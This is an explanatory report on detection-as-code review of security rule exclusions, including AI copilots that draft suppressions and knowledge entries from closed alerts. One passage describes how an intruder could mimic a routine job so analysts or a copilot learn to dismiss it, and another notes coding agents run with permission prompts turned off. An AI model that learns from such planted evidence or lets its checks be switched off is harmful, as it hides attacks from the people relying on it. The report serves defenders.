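# Detection-as-code review of AI-proposed suppressions and knowledge changes

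## Detection rules, false alarms and the detection-as-code workflow

Detection-as-code means managing security detection rules like software, as files under version control with automated tests, peer review and automated deployment. A detection rule is a standing query over an organisation's log records that raises an alert when a record matches. Harmless activity triggers many alerts, so security teams keep adding exceptions to their rules, but an attacker might use any exception to avoid detection. AI assistants now propose some of these exceptions. They also recommend which alerts to dismiss, based partly on stored notes about what is normal in the organisation.

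### From log record to alert

A laptop writes a log record when a program starts, a server writes one when somebody logs in, and a network sensor writes one when two machines connect. These records go to a central platform, the SIEM (security information and event management system), which stores them, runs detection rules over them and puts the alerts in a queue. Analysts in a security operations centre decide which of the queued alerts to investigate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied four years of alerts at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where the SIEM takes in network monitoring, system logs, Linux audit logs, lists of known bad addresses and the output of decoy machines.

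The queue is mostly noise, and arithmetic explains a good part of that. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Now give the site a detector that catches every one of those 20 and misfires on only one harmless record in a thousand. The chance that a given alert is real is:

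(0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02

About 98 alerts in 100 are false, from a detector that most people would call excellent. Better detection of attacks can't help, because the detector already catches all of them. Only the false alarm rate moves the answer: cut it to one in 100,000 and about two thirds of alerts are real. Axelsson doubted that security staff would tolerate even a 50% share of false alarms. (He had to borrow that evidence from power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run the experiment on intrusion detection.)

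Measured numbers look no better than those for Axelsson's imaginary site. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day at a centre with nine staff, and could tie 0.01% of them to successful attacks. That centre guards an unusually open research network, so a company behind a firewall may well see fewer. But *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in under a week from 44 servers at one company. Only six rules fired, and 1,866 of the alerts came from an attack the researchers staged. In a simulated corporate network that they also examined, two of 130,000 network alerts came from the attack there.

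*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, reports a much lower false positive rate of 40.2%, which it describes as close to production. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark started from cases that had already reached an investigation, while the other counts include every alert the rules produced.

The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven operations centres and found that most of what the interviewees called false positives were correct matches on legitimate activity. For example, a rule correctly detects an outdated Java version, but the organisation has accepted it because an old system needs it. Yang and colleagues placed 49% of their alerts in this category, and at least another 27% were real attacks that failed.

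When a rule fires correctly on authorised activity, it may have no bug to fix. Instead, somebody has to record the missing local fact, such as "the backup software does this every night", where it will stop the next alert.

### How an exclusion looks in a rule

Teams usually write it in the rule itself. Sigma is a vendor-neutral rule format, which a converter translates into the query language of a team's SIEM. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) dates the first commit in Sigma's public repository to December 2016. The shortened rule below, from that repository, alerts when someone deletes or disables an important Windows scheduled task, which an intruder might do to switch off a machine's defences.

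```yaml
title: Important scheduled task deleted
logsource:
  product: windows
  service: security
detection:
  selection:
    EventID:
      - 4699
      - 4701
    TaskName|contains:
      - '\Windows\Windows Defender\'
      - '\Windows\BitLocker'
  condition: selection
```

The `logsource` block names the stream of records that the rule reads. To match `selection`, a record must match every field, but it needs to match only one of the values listed for each field. So a record raises an alert if its event number is 4699 (task deleted) or 4701 (task disabled), and its task name contains one of the two paths. The full file also includes a permanent identifier, a severity level and labels for the attack technique. A rule like this tests each record separately, so whether a record raises an alert depends only on the rule's text and that record's contents.

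In December 2022 the maintainer Florian Roth found that upgrades of Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, were setting the rule off, because each upgrade removes the program's tasks and adds them again. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, reproduce the fix:

```diff
+  filter:
+    SubjectUserName|endswith: '$'
-  condition: selection
+  condition: selection and not filter
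```

Windows gives each computer its own account, with a name that ends in a dollar sign. After the change, the rule does not alert when the computer's account, rather than a person's, deletes the task. Wazuh, which makes an open-source security platform, describes "selection and not filter" as the standard pattern for reducing false positives.

The fix is sensible, but it covers more than the Defender upgrades that prompted it. The filter applies to every task on the list, including BitLocker's, and an intruder who has taken full control of a machine can act under the machine's own account.

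Adding an exclusion can take an even smaller edit when the rule already has a filter. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran show an example in a rule that guards LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. The edit only added one program path to an existing list of trusted programs, and the `condition` line stayed the same.

### Why teams exclude instead of rewriting

Someone with a noisy rule has other options. They could rewrite it to be more precise, lower its severity, or delete it. (They could also get rid of whatever harmless software is causing the noise, but security teams rarely have the authority.)

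Rewriting a rule is the right answer when the rule is too broad. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* gives the example of a rule that fires whenever anyone creates a service on a remote machine. Narrowing it to services installed in non-standard folders improves it for everybody. But the company's software deployment server still triggers it on every deployment, and making the general logic more precise won't change that, because the server is doing what the rule describes. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also point out that rewriting in general takes a lot of work, that someone has to revalidate the result, and that the record often contains nothing to distinguish the harmless case from the hostile one.

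People choose to add an exclusion to a noisy rule because it works immediately and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. Excluding one server and one service account takes only two conditions. Lowering the rule's severity does not reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes its protection along with the noise.

The problems with an exclusion appear later, and often affect someone other than the person who added it. Elastic notes that an exception prevents the alert record from being created, so an investigator who needs it months later has only the raw logs, if the company kept them. Elastic's *Tune detection rules* describes a compromise in which the team excludes the authorised activity from the original rule, then makes a copy of the rule that matches only that activity and has a lower risk score. This keeps the alerts but separates them from urgent work. It takes more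 work than adding an exclusion alone, and leaves the team with two rules to maintain. Removing an exclusion also takes work, because someone has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still holds. Most exclusions in the public Sigma rules stay in force for years.

From here on, "suppression" means any change that keeps an alert from reaching a person. This includes exclusions, entries on an allowlist (a list of trusted files, accounts, addresses or hosts) and plain-language instructions to an AI assistant. Vendors use the term in different ways; Elastic, for instance, uses it to mean folding repeated alerts into the first one.

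### From the console to the repository

The quick way to add an exclusion is in the SIEM's web console. In Elastic's walkthrough, the analyst opens the rule, selects the exceptions tab, enters a field, an operator and a value, and clicks a button. The example excludes any process named "myautomatedbuild", and no step involves a second person. In Security Onion, another monitoring platform, a custom filter is active by default once the analyst saves it.

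Andrea Fortuna's *Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* (2026) describes a rule that fires 4,000 times in one night. The post-mortem finds that someone edited it in the console six weeks earlier, with no documentation, no review and no way to revert the change. Some consoles have better safeguards, and Elastic says that its exceptions are auditable and that users can remove them at any time. But review is still useful because someone checks the change before it goes live, while an audit trail helps only after the damage.

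With detection-as-code, an edit goes through that review and several other checks before it changes the live rule. The scheduled-task exclusion from earlier would go through these checks at a company that runs the full workflow.

The rule is a text file in a repository, almost always under Git, a program that keeps every version along with its author and date. An engineer adds the filter on a branch, which is a working copy that doesn't affect the deployed rules, and then opens a pull request. This is a proposal to change the main version. It shows colleagues the difference line by line, with a written reason, and the change then waits for approval.

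Opening the request starts the pipeline, a series of automated checks. Some confirm that the file parses and has the required fields, while others test the rule's behaviour. Fortuna's minimum is two sample events for each rule, a malicious one that the rule must match and a benign one that it must not. The malicious sample serves as a must-alert test. It is the more important of the two for exclusions, because it can show that a new filter suppresses the attack along with the false alarms. A team can also run a backtest, which applies the changed rule to stored logs and lists the past alerts that would disappear.

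Next a colleague reads the change and approves it, asks questions or refuses. Fortuna wants at least one reviewer who did not write the rule. Some teams go further with a two-person rule, under which no change takes effect on one person's authority alone. After approval, someone merges the request into the main version, and the pipeline deploys the new rule to every SIEM that needs it. If the rule causes problems, the team reverts to the previous version. NVISO's *Detection Engineering* lists the ability to revert among the main benefits, together with a record of who changed what and why.

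*Detectors as Code*, the white paper in which David Burkett and Brandon Poole of the security firm Soteria set out this workflow, recommends watching each newly deployed rule and reverting it if it produces a flood of alerts. This check doesn't catch an exclusion that is too broad, because such an exclusion reduces alerts, which is also the result the team wanted.

Magonia's *A Five Year Retrospective on Detection as Code*, written by one of the white paper's authors, calls the white paper the first public paper on the concept, but adds that a few advanced teams were already working this way without talking about it. In his September 2020 post *Can We Have “Detection as Code”?*, Anton Chuvakin argued for the name and anticipated the objection that people were already keeping rules for Snort, an early intrusion detector, in version control in 1999. He answered that storage was only a small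 part of the idea, which also included metrics, content that teams could reuse, and systematic testing for both rules that never fire and rules that fire without cause.

Adoption of detection-as-code is partial. SANS and Anvilogic's *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 307 practitioners, of whom 62% reported version control for their rules, 58% peer review and 42% an automated pipeline. Anvilogic sells detection tooling and the figures are self-reported, so true adoption may be lower. Even if the figures are accurate, a large share of teams have nobody reviewing an exclusion before it goes live.

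### Security copilots and their knowledge entries

A security copilot is an AI assistant, built on a language model, that investigates alerts, recommends verdicts or proposes changes to rules. A SANS (2026) survey found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

When a copilot proposes an exclusion like the one above, the result is ordinary rule text that a reviewer can read and a pipeline can test. A copilot can also rely on knowledge entries, which are stored statements it consults when judging alerts, such as "the IT department uses this remote-access tool for support". An analyst may have typed the entry, or the copilot may have derived it from how analysts closed earlier alerts.

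Suppressions and knowledge entries both record local facts. A suppression's filter applies only to log records that match its conditions, but the model has to infer how widely a knowledge entry applies from its text and the alert. A note about the support team's remote-access tool could therefore also make the model more likely to dismiss an alert about an intruder using the same tool, perhaps one from a rule that nobody had in mind when they approved the note.

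The workflow developed when people wrote the changes. A colleague who proposes an exclusion has usually seen the noisy alert, knows something about the server behind it and can answer questions about it. A copilot can propose as many changes as the team will accept, at any hour, each with a plausible written reason. Practitioners seem wary. In the SANS and Anvilogic survey, 83% use AI tools, but only 42% trust them for core work such as tuning rules. Fortuna also warns that automation deploys a badly tested rule as fast as a well-tested one. Do version control, tests, peer review and second approvals still catch a bad suppression when software writes the changes?

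## How an AI system comes to propose a suppression or a knowledge change

A proposed suppression usually begins when someone closes an alert as harmless. The system traces the alert to the rule that raised it, looks for what it shares with other closed alerts, then drafts and submits a change that would have prevented them. The change may be an exclusion in the rule's text, an allowlist entry, an instruction in plain English or a new fact for the copilot to remember. Of these, only the exclusion normally passes through the team's repository.

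### Why teams want more suppressions

Most alerts were false long before anyone used a copilot, so the demand for suppressions isn't new. But AI tools have started to trigger false alerts too. A coding agent opens command shells, reads stored credentials and downloads packages as part of ordinary work, and detection rules written before such agents existed flag these actions as signs of an intrusion. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a company that sells AI triage of alerts. Only about 73,000 (0.43%) came from the use of AI tools, but the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

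Fishbein classed 94.1% of these AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as risky behaviour and 0.02% as real attacks. There were about 15 real attacks, and in none of them had an organisation's own AI agent caused the compromise. Even the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app sets off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected". One rule at one customer produced 55% of all the critical alerts, because a developer's coding agent was using a standard Windows tool to set up its working environment. A team would understandably want an exclusion for that activity.

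Excluding a whole category of this noise would be a mistake, though. Many developers start their coding agents with a flag that lets the agent act without asking permission. Fishbein describes these runs as both the main security risk in the data and the largest single source of false positives. A team that excluded them would get far fewer alerts but would no longer see who had turned off the permission prompts.

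Intezer's platform automatically suppressed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, so no analyst saw them. It gave a benign verdict to only 79.8%, which means it must have suppressed at least 1.9% of the alerts, or roughly 1,400, without judging them benign.

### From closed alerts to a draft

A hypothetical company has a rule that alerts on every encoded command in PowerShell, the command shell built into Windows, because attackers use the encoding to hide what a command does. Administrators also use it, to avoid trouble with quotation marks. The rule fires 400 times in 30 days. Of those alerts, 392 come from the deployment agent, a small non-AI program that the IT department uses to install software on its servers. The other eight have various causes.

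First, someone has to close the alerts. Panther's *AI Detection Engineering* cites a study of security operations centres in which investigations averaged 12.5 minutes. At that rate, the 392 alerts would take analysts about 82 hours a month. In practice, analysts would soon recognise the pattern and close each alert at a glance, or a copilot would close them.

Panther notes that a "false positive" verdict is a weaker signal when nobody records why the alert was false. The reason matters because a failed attack calls for neither a rewrite nor an exclusion, since the next attempt may succeed. Failed attacks were common at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied. If analysts there gave them the same label as alerts from the nightly backup, a system that used only the labels would treat the failed attacks as noise to filter out.

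An alert carries its rule's name, so the two are easy to link, but finding what the closed alerts have in common takes more care. DevToCash's *Build a Falco Alert Triage Agent* (2026), a how-to article, gives code for this step. Falco is an open-source tool that raises alerts on suspicious behaviour in containers, the isolated packages in which many companies run their software. Ordinary code, with no language model, gives each alert a fingerprint made from seven fields, including the rule, the software image, the process, its parent process and the user. The fingerprint leaves out identifiers that differ between copies of the same program, so 30 copies doing the same thing count as one behaviour. A weekly query selects the fingerprints with at least 20 alerts from at least three copies.

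The choice of fields matters because every alert with the same fingerprint gets the same treatment. DevToCash's fingerprint doesn't include the command line. If a rule fires when a user runs a routine script in a shell, and again when the same user's shell copies a file of passwords, both alerts could end up in the same group.

DevToCash partly makes up for this by looking up facts before it asks a model for a verdict. When a shell opens in a container, the code searches the audit log for a matching request within ten seconds either side. A match means a named account requested the shell, while no match suggests the software in the container opened it by itself. If none of the shells in a group has a match, the code escalates the group to a person before the model runs. Otherwise the model picks one of five verdicts. It can then only open a pull request that adds a narrow exception. It can't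 disable a rule or touch a protected list of rules that catch active break-ins.

Now the system has to draft a filter. At the invented company, all 392 alerts have the same parent process, which is the program that started PowerShell. Its file is called `deployagent.exe`, it sits in the same folder every time, and every alert comes from one group of servers. The draft could use any or all of these facts. Here are two versions in Sigma's format:

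```yaml
# Proposal A
filter:
  ParentImage|endswith: '\deployagent.exe'
condition: selection and not filter

# Proposal B (remove after 90 days)
filter:
  ParentImage: 'C:\Program Files\DeployAgent\deployagent.exe'
  Computer|startswith: 'APP-SRV-'
condition: selection and not filter
```

Proposal A excludes any parent process named `deployagent.exe`, in any folder and on any machine. Proposal B excludes only the program at its full path, on the one server group, for 90 days. Proposal C leaves the rule unchanged and adds a knowledge entry for the copilot: "PowerShell started by the deployment agent is expected."

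A and B would have removed the same 392 alerts over the past month, and C would probably have led the copilot to dismiss them too. A system that scores its drafts by the false positives they remove would therefore not rank B above the others. It may rank A highest, because A keeps working when IT installs the agent on new servers. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, part of a maturity model for AI in detection engineering, calls the extreme case "tuning to silence", in which a rule keeps getting narrower until it fires for almost nothing. Tests that use attacks instead of old false alarms can distinguish A from B.

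### Four outputs and where they take effect

| Output | In the example | Where it takes effect | Normally in the repository? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in rule text | Proposal A or B | In the SIEM, whenever it runs that rule | Yes, if the team practises detection-as-code |
| Allowlist entry | The agent's file on a list of trusted programs | In every rule or product that uses the list | Sometimes |
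| Plain-language instruction | "Suppress alerts for PowerShell started by the deployment agent" | In an AI agent, after a rule has fired | No |
| Knowledge entry | Proposal C | In the copilot, whenever it treats the entry as relevant | No |

An allowlist entry can affect more rules than an exclusion, because many rules may share one list. Some teams keep their lists as files beside the rules, where a pull request shows each addition. Other lists exist only in a product's settings, as do other suppressions made in a console. Sophos, for example, lets an administrator with the highest level of access use a menu next to an unwanted detection to create a rule that hides similar detections in the future. The product allows up to 25 of these rules.

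A plain-language instruction to apply a suppression can look almost identical to a knowledge entry, which only gives the copilot a fact to take into account.

The person who closes an alert may not know which output will result. Red Canary, which monitors customers' systems, offers a checkbox for threats that a customer has marked as authorised. According to its *Understanding the I would prefer not to see threats in the future Checkbox*, ticking the box for low-severity unwanted software automatically creates an exclusion. For anything else, it adds a lasting note to the customer's account. The note guides Red Canary's staff but doesn't guarantee suppression. If the threat counts as suspicious activity, ticking the box may also help produce a draft instruction for an AI agent.

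### Panther: a pull request for each fix

Panther makes a SIEM whose rules are Python code. Databricks (2026) announced in June 2026 that it intended to buy the company. Panther's *Detection that improves itself over time* describes a loop that closely fits the detection-as-code workflow. When an analyst closes an alert as a false positive, the AI finds the rule that raised it and checks whether better logic would have prevented the alert. If so, it opens a pull request in the team's GitHub repository, with a plain-language explanation and unit tests. Panther promises that nothing deploys until a person approves it. Proposal A or B would arrive as a pull request of this kind.

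But a person can approve an AI's suggestion without a review in a repository. Panther also documents a simpler method, in which an analyst asks the AI for tuning advice and gets back code snippets to use as they see fit. Whether the resulting edit gets a full review depends on the company's setup. With Panther's GitHub App, which is in open beta, an edit to a supported type of rule in the web console opens a pull request. Without the app, Panther explains, the console saves the edit straight to the live system, so one person's click is enough. Even with the app, an edit to an existing rule won't open a pull request if the rule is missing from the repository, according to Panther's *PRs not pushing to my GitHub repository*.

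The vendor, Panther, says that the loop cut false positives by 85% at Docker and the time spent on tuning by 70% at Infoblox. Its article *AI Detection Engineering* attributes the Docker result to both the move to detection-as-code and AI-assisted tuning, so the AI's share is unknown. In a study of operations centres that the article cites, a feedback loop had a smaller effect. It lowered the false positive rate from 65% to 50%, which amounts to about 46% fewer false positives if the number of real alerts stayed the same. None of these figures measures missed attacks, which could increase if a team cut false positives by deleting rules.

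### Red Canary: instructions that an AI agent applies

Red Canary leaves the customer's rules unchanged and puts the suppression in an AI agent that reviews threats before the customer hears about them. Red Canary (2026) released the feature in January, and Zscaler now calls the service Zscaler MDR in its documentation. The customer's administrator types an instruction for the agent. One example in Red Canary's *Configure Customizations* (2026) suppresses any threat whose main process is named "BlackBear" because that program is only for testing. This example is Proposal A in plain English and has the same weakness, since anyone can give a file that name.

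According to Red Canary's *Customizations*, an AI workflow checks whether the instruction is appropriate and specific enough, and may accept it, reject it or suggest changes. An administrator sets it to "Active" and may leave the reason field blank. From then on, the Threat Review Agent consults the instruction each time it evaluates a suspicious activity. When the agent suppresses something, it leaves a comment with its reasoning and a link to the instruction it used.

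This design can handle local facts that are awkward to write as a filter. One sample instruction covers staff who often travel to Europe and India, if they sign in from a registered device and pass the company's access policy. Red Canary also limits the damage a bad instruction can do. The agent can't suppress anything classed as malware, it treats a threat as real unless an instruction justifies otherwise, and Red Canary may override an instruction when it is highly confident that a threat is real.

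The documented steps don't include a backtest or a second approver. An AI, probably the Customization Review Agent on Red Canary's list of agents, does the first check. Suppressed threats remain visible in the portal, but by default the customer isn't notified of them and they don't appear in reports. Zscaler's *Manage Suppressed Threats* notes that reopening a threat does not put it back in the reports.

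Since March 2026 the system has also drafted instructions itself, from comments that customers leave when they close a threat as authorised. In Red Canary's example, a customer comments that staff may use Zoom from personal devices, even over a VPN, and that conditional access (the policy that decides which sign-ins to allow) had allowed this sign-in. The system drafts a standing instruction to suppress threats for Zoom sign-ins from unmanaged devices, including those from unknown VPNs. The draft doesn't mention conditional access, although the customer gave it as one of two reasons why this sign-in was harmless.

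Someone still has to activate the draft, and a careful administrator might spot what is missing. But they would have to compare the draft with the original comment, because the draft seems complete on its own.

Straka's *The key of AI* reports that early customers saw up to 80% fewer false positives in identity-related detections. This too is a vendor's figure, and "up to" describes the best result, so the typical customer's reduction could be much smaller.

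### Microsoft: lessons from analysts' corrections

The idea of learning from analysts' responses predates today's copilots. Microsoft offered a preview feature in Sentinel, its SIEM, that applied machine learning to customers' data and incident responses to recommend rule changes. Microsoft's newer Security Alert Triage Agent goes further by storing what it learns in its own memory, but so far it learns only from email alerts, such as those raised when an employee reports phishing.

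According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent examines the reported email and, if it classifies the email as harmless, closes the alert as a false positive. An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can change it and write a reason. By default, this only creates a record. To influence later verdicts, the analyst also has to select "Use this feedback to teach the agent", and can then preview the "lesson" the agent has drawn from the reason. The software checks that the lesson is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as supporting evidence whenever a similar email arrives.

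The preview is useful because it shows the analyst how the AI has generalised from one case. Microsoft also warns against vague lessons, and gives as a bad example the lesson that an email with a positive tone in its subject line is legitimate. But the conflict check compares a new lesson only with earlier feedback. If an analyst teaches the agent that file-sharing emails from a certain supplier are safe, the check does not test what would happen if an attacker took over the supplier's account.

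An analyst needs at least the agent's permissions to teach it, and can write, preview and save a lesson alone. Only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson. The feedback page records who submitted each lesson and when, but lessons don't go through a pull request, and removing the agent deletes all the feedback. Rules differ between products. In Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, Owners and Contributors can both add and remove feedback.

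Microsoft also tells customers to turn off any tuning rules that would close these alerts before the agent sees them. At companies that do this, some decisions that used to depend on fixed conditions now depend on the agent's judgement and stored lessons.

### How a wrong verdict becomes a plausible proposal

All of these systems start from a judgement that some activity was harmless. If that judgement is wrong, the system can carry out every later step as intended and still ask the reviewer to approve a change that hides an attack. It can count the alerts correctly, write a valid filter and accurately report how many alerts the team closed.

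The Hacker News (2026) gives Intezer's own figure of 98% accuracy for its verdicts on 25 million alerts. If that is right, 500,000 verdicts were wrong, though some of those would be harmless activity flagged as dangerous. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* also reports that in more than 1.6% of its live scans of computers, malicious code was still running after the security software had reported the threat as resolved. Intezer sells these investigations and has an interest in finding such cases, but evidently some threats reported as resolved are still active.

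Grouping alerts makes a mistake look better supported than it is. The invented company's 392 closed alerts are weaker evidence that the deployment agent is harmless than 392 independent judgments would be, because analysts who have seen the first 20 will probably close the rest out of habit, and a copilot will tend to give the same answer to the same pattern. If an intruder had used the deployment agent for three of those commands, the three alerts would share the group's parent process, folder and servers, so the draft would cover them along with the other 389.

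An attacker can also produce the evidence deliberately. Suppose an intruder makes their activity resemble a routine job and does nothing alarming for a few weeks. Analysts or a copilot close the resulting alerts, and the system groups them and proposes that the team ignore that behaviour in future. The intruder can do this without touching the repository or stealing an engineer's password. A volume threshold like DevToCash's gives little protection, because any behaviour that happens often enough will pass it.

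Checking the alerts against a separate source is a better defence. The company could compare the 392 alerts with the list of installations that IT had scheduled, and hold back any that didn't match. An intruder would then have to tamper with the schedule as well as imitate the agent. The check depends on the schedule being complete and accurate, and many companies keep patchy records of this kind.

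A bad suppression hides the alerts that might have exposed it. Panther warns that analysts won't come across wrongly suppressed attacks in their normal work. It recommends lowering an alert's severity instead of removing the alert, and regularly checking samples of suppressed alerts. The effects of a mistaken knowledge entry could spread further. If the copilot relies on Proposal C to close new alerts and the tuning loop counts those closures as fresh evidence, the entry will help justify the next exclusion.

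## Version control and what nine years of rule history show

A suppression can stay in force long after everyone has forgotten the alerts that prompted it. Version control should help, because it keeps a record of every change to a rule. How much it helps depends on what people write down when they make a change, and on whether the rules in the repository are the ones running.

### What a commit contains

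When a team merges an exclusion, Git stores it as a commit, which holds the changed lines, the author's name, the date and a message. For the scheduled-task exclusion described earlier, Florian Roth's message was "fix: FPs with Important Scheduled Task Deleted" ("FPs" are false positives), and a comment in the rule gives the Defender upgrades as the cause. Someone reviewing the filter years later can find out in a couple of minutes why it exists.

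Roth's November 2021 edit to the LSASS rule, which excluded a Windows background-task program called `taskhostw.exe`, is harder to interpret. The message was "fix: FPs noticed with Aurora", which helps only readers who know that Aurora is a product that runs Sigma rules. Roth also didn't update the rule's "modified" date.

Neither commit includes the alerts that prompted it, names a person who would know when the exclusion is no longer needed, or sets a date to review it. Git doesn't require any of this, and it accepts almost any text as a message. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran matched 1,203 exclusions in the public Sigma rules to a single commit each, and only 30.9% of those commits had a subject line with words like "false positive", "noisy" or "legitimate". The share was 3.0% for revisions that left the exclusions alone or merely rewrote them, so the words are informative when they appear. The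 other exclusions may be explained in different words or in the pull request discussion, but someone reading the rule's history would have to search for the explanation.

*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 professionals who write or revise network detection rules. Six of them asked for better documentation, such as a history of past changes and actions, making it the most commonly requested improvement.

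A team can close most of the gap by adding fields for evidence, owner and expiry date to its pull request form and having the pipeline reject any change that leaves them blank. Some products have a similar setting. Splunk's SIEM can keep versions of its own rules, and the note on each new version is optional unless an administrator requires it.

An AI assistant could do better than most people here, because the system that drafts an exclusion already has the list of closed alerts and can attach it. A long, fluent message can't replace that list. A message like "Observed 392 benign events from the deployment agent" only repeats the analysts' verdicts, and a reviewer needs the alerts themselves to check them.

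### When the live rule differs from the repository

The history also covers only changes made through the repository. If someone edits a rule in the SIEM's web console, the deployed rule no longer matches the file in the repository. Elastic's *Core Component*, part of a guide to detection-as-code, calls this drift.

Suppose an analyst at a company using Microsoft Sentinel adds an exclusion in the console to stop a flood of alerts. Microsoft's *Deploy content as code from your repository* warns that the next deployment of that content will overwrite the edit unless somebody exports it to the repository. By default, though, a deployment includes only the files that have changed since the last one, so the exclusion probably stays live until a colleague edits the same rule, possibly months later. Until then, the pipeline's must-alert tests run against a version of the rule that isn't live. When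 the colleague's unrelated change is deployed, it overwrites the exclusion and the flood of alerts returns, but nothing in the commit shows why.

Deletion has a similar problem. If a team deletes a file from the repository, Sentinel keeps the deployed copy until someone deletes that too. The repository can hold automation rules as well as detection rules, and automation rules can close incidents automatically. A team could therefore delete a suppression from its repository and still have it running.

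Other products handle the conflict differently. Panther's *What happens to my detection code if I make changes* says that for Python rules, the later edit replaces the earlier one without any attempt to merge them. For rules built in Panther's visual editor, the same article says that an upload preserves any filters added in the console. Another Panther help article, last updated on the same day, says that uploading a rule without a filter field deletes its filters. The two articles may be describing different kinds of rules. A team that plans to rely on either behaviour should test it on a harmless rule first.

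Some exclusions are deliberately kept outside the rule's text. Splunk's *Use ESCU tuning and filter macros to optimize detections* describes a separate filter macro for each of its published rules. The macro is a named piece of query text that the rule refers to, and it starts out empty so that the customer can add exclusions. Splunk can then update the rule without erasing those exclusions, but comparing two versions of the rule won't show them, so the team has to keep the macros under version control as well. Sigma added a similar feature in August 2024, with standalone filters that can apply one exclusion to many rules.

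People also suppress alerts without changing any rule. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied a security provider that had kept its own rules in a repository since 2008. When a rule flooded the analysts with false positives, staff could suppress its alerts by hand.

The simplest remedy, which Elastic recommends, is to export the live rules regularly and compare them with the repository. A team can also copy console edits into the repository automatically. This keeps the repository consistent with the live rules, but each edit goes live before anyone reviews it and then looks much like every other commit in the history.

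### How to find an exclusion in a rule's history

With a complete history, researchers can study what happens to exclusions after a team adds them. Companies almost never publish their own rules, because the rules would show an attacker what the company can't detect. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used Sigma's public repository, to which practitioners from many organisations contribute. They started with 4,204 rules, of which 2,355 had at least one change to their detection logic between December 2016 and April 2026. Those rules had 8,234 such changes, each between two consecutive versions of a rule, and the study classifies each one.

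No label in a Sigma rule marks a revision as a suppression. The two researchers first tried to find suppressions by comparing which conditions each version of a rule has and how "and", "or" and "not" connect them. Most of the results they inspected were housekeeping, such as renamed files and the removal of an outdated way of writing file hashes. They then switched to counting.

The unit they count is the predicate, which is a test of one field, such as `SubjectUserName|endswith: '$'`. A field with a list of values is still one predicate, however long the list. For each version of a rule they compute:

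- *E*ₚ, the number of distinct predicates in its exclusions
- *E*ᵥ, the number of values inside those predicates
- *S*ₚ, the number of predicates that determine what the rule looks for, leaving out any that match everything

Writing Δ for the change from one version to the next, a revision counts as a suppression when

(Δ*E*ₚ > 0, or Δ*E*ₚ = 0 and Δ*E*ᵥ > 0) and Δ*S*ₚ ≤ 0.

This means the exclusions grew but what the rule looks for did not. In a relaxation, the exclusions shrank instead, and what the rule looks for did not grow.

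Roth's edit to the LSASS rule shows why the values need a count of their own. Shortened, it looks like this:

```diff
   filter1:
     SourceImage:
       - '...\taskmgr.exe'
       - '...\MBAMService.exe'
       - '...\mbupdatr.exe'
+      - '...\taskhostw.exe'
```

`SourceImage` was one predicate both before and after the edit, so Δ*E*ₚ = 0 and a structural comparison would show no new condition. The list went from three values to four, so Δ*E*ᵥ = 1. Nothing else in the rule changed, so Δ*S*ₚ = 0 and the revision is a suppression. After the edit, `taskhostw.exe` could open the memory of the process that holds login credentials without raising this alert.

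The requirement on *S*ₚ exists because some revisions add exclusions along with new coverage. In one case, a maintainer extended a rule to an additional type of event and added a "not" condition so the new part would not fire on records with an empty field. The rule had more exclusions but detected more than before. The test puts revisions like this in a separate class.

### How far to trust the count

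One author checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand, without seeing the commit messages. Of the revisions that the test had classified as suppressions, the author could decide on 58 and agreed with 48, which gives a precision of 0.828 (95% confidence interval 0.711 to 0.904). The estimated recall, the share of real suppressions that the test finds, is 0.911.

The recall estimate is less certain than it looks. The test found no change to the exclusions in 5,861 of the 8,234 revisions, and the rater reached a decision on only 13 of those. None of the 13 was a missed suppression, but a single miss would have represented about 450 in the full set and lowered the estimated recall to roughly 0.70. There was also only one rater, who discussed 15 of the 120 items with Anthropic's Claude and couldn't decide on 27 of the 120 from the changed text alone.

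Dhananjeyan and Kumaran list three kinds of edit that the test gets wrong:

- A maintainer replaces several specific exclusions with one broad one. In one rule, a wildcard covering a whole program folder replaced two named programs. The counts went down, so the test recorded a relaxation, although the rule now ignored more.
- One revision removes an exclusion and adds a different one. The counts come out even, and the test finds no net change.
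- Someone deletes a duplicate path that differs only in its capital letters. Windows ignores capitals in paths, so the rule behaves as before, but the test records a relaxation.

All three make the growth of exclusions look smaller than it is, so the researchers call their results a floor. But the definition also allows errors in the other direction. In the previous section's example of an invented company, replacing Proposal A with Proposal B would raise the number of exclusion predicates from one to two, because B tests the server's name as well as the program's path. That change would count as a suppression, even though the rule would alert on more activity afterwards. Errors of this kind should be among the 10 in 58 that the rater rejected, so calling the results a floor seems a little too confident. Still, these errors are unlikely to overturn such a lopsided result.

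### Exclusions pile up

The test found 1,642 suppressions and 304 relaxations, or 5.4 exclusions added for each one withdrawn. Even if only 82.8% of the suppressions but all of the relaxations are real, the ratio is about 4.5 to 1.

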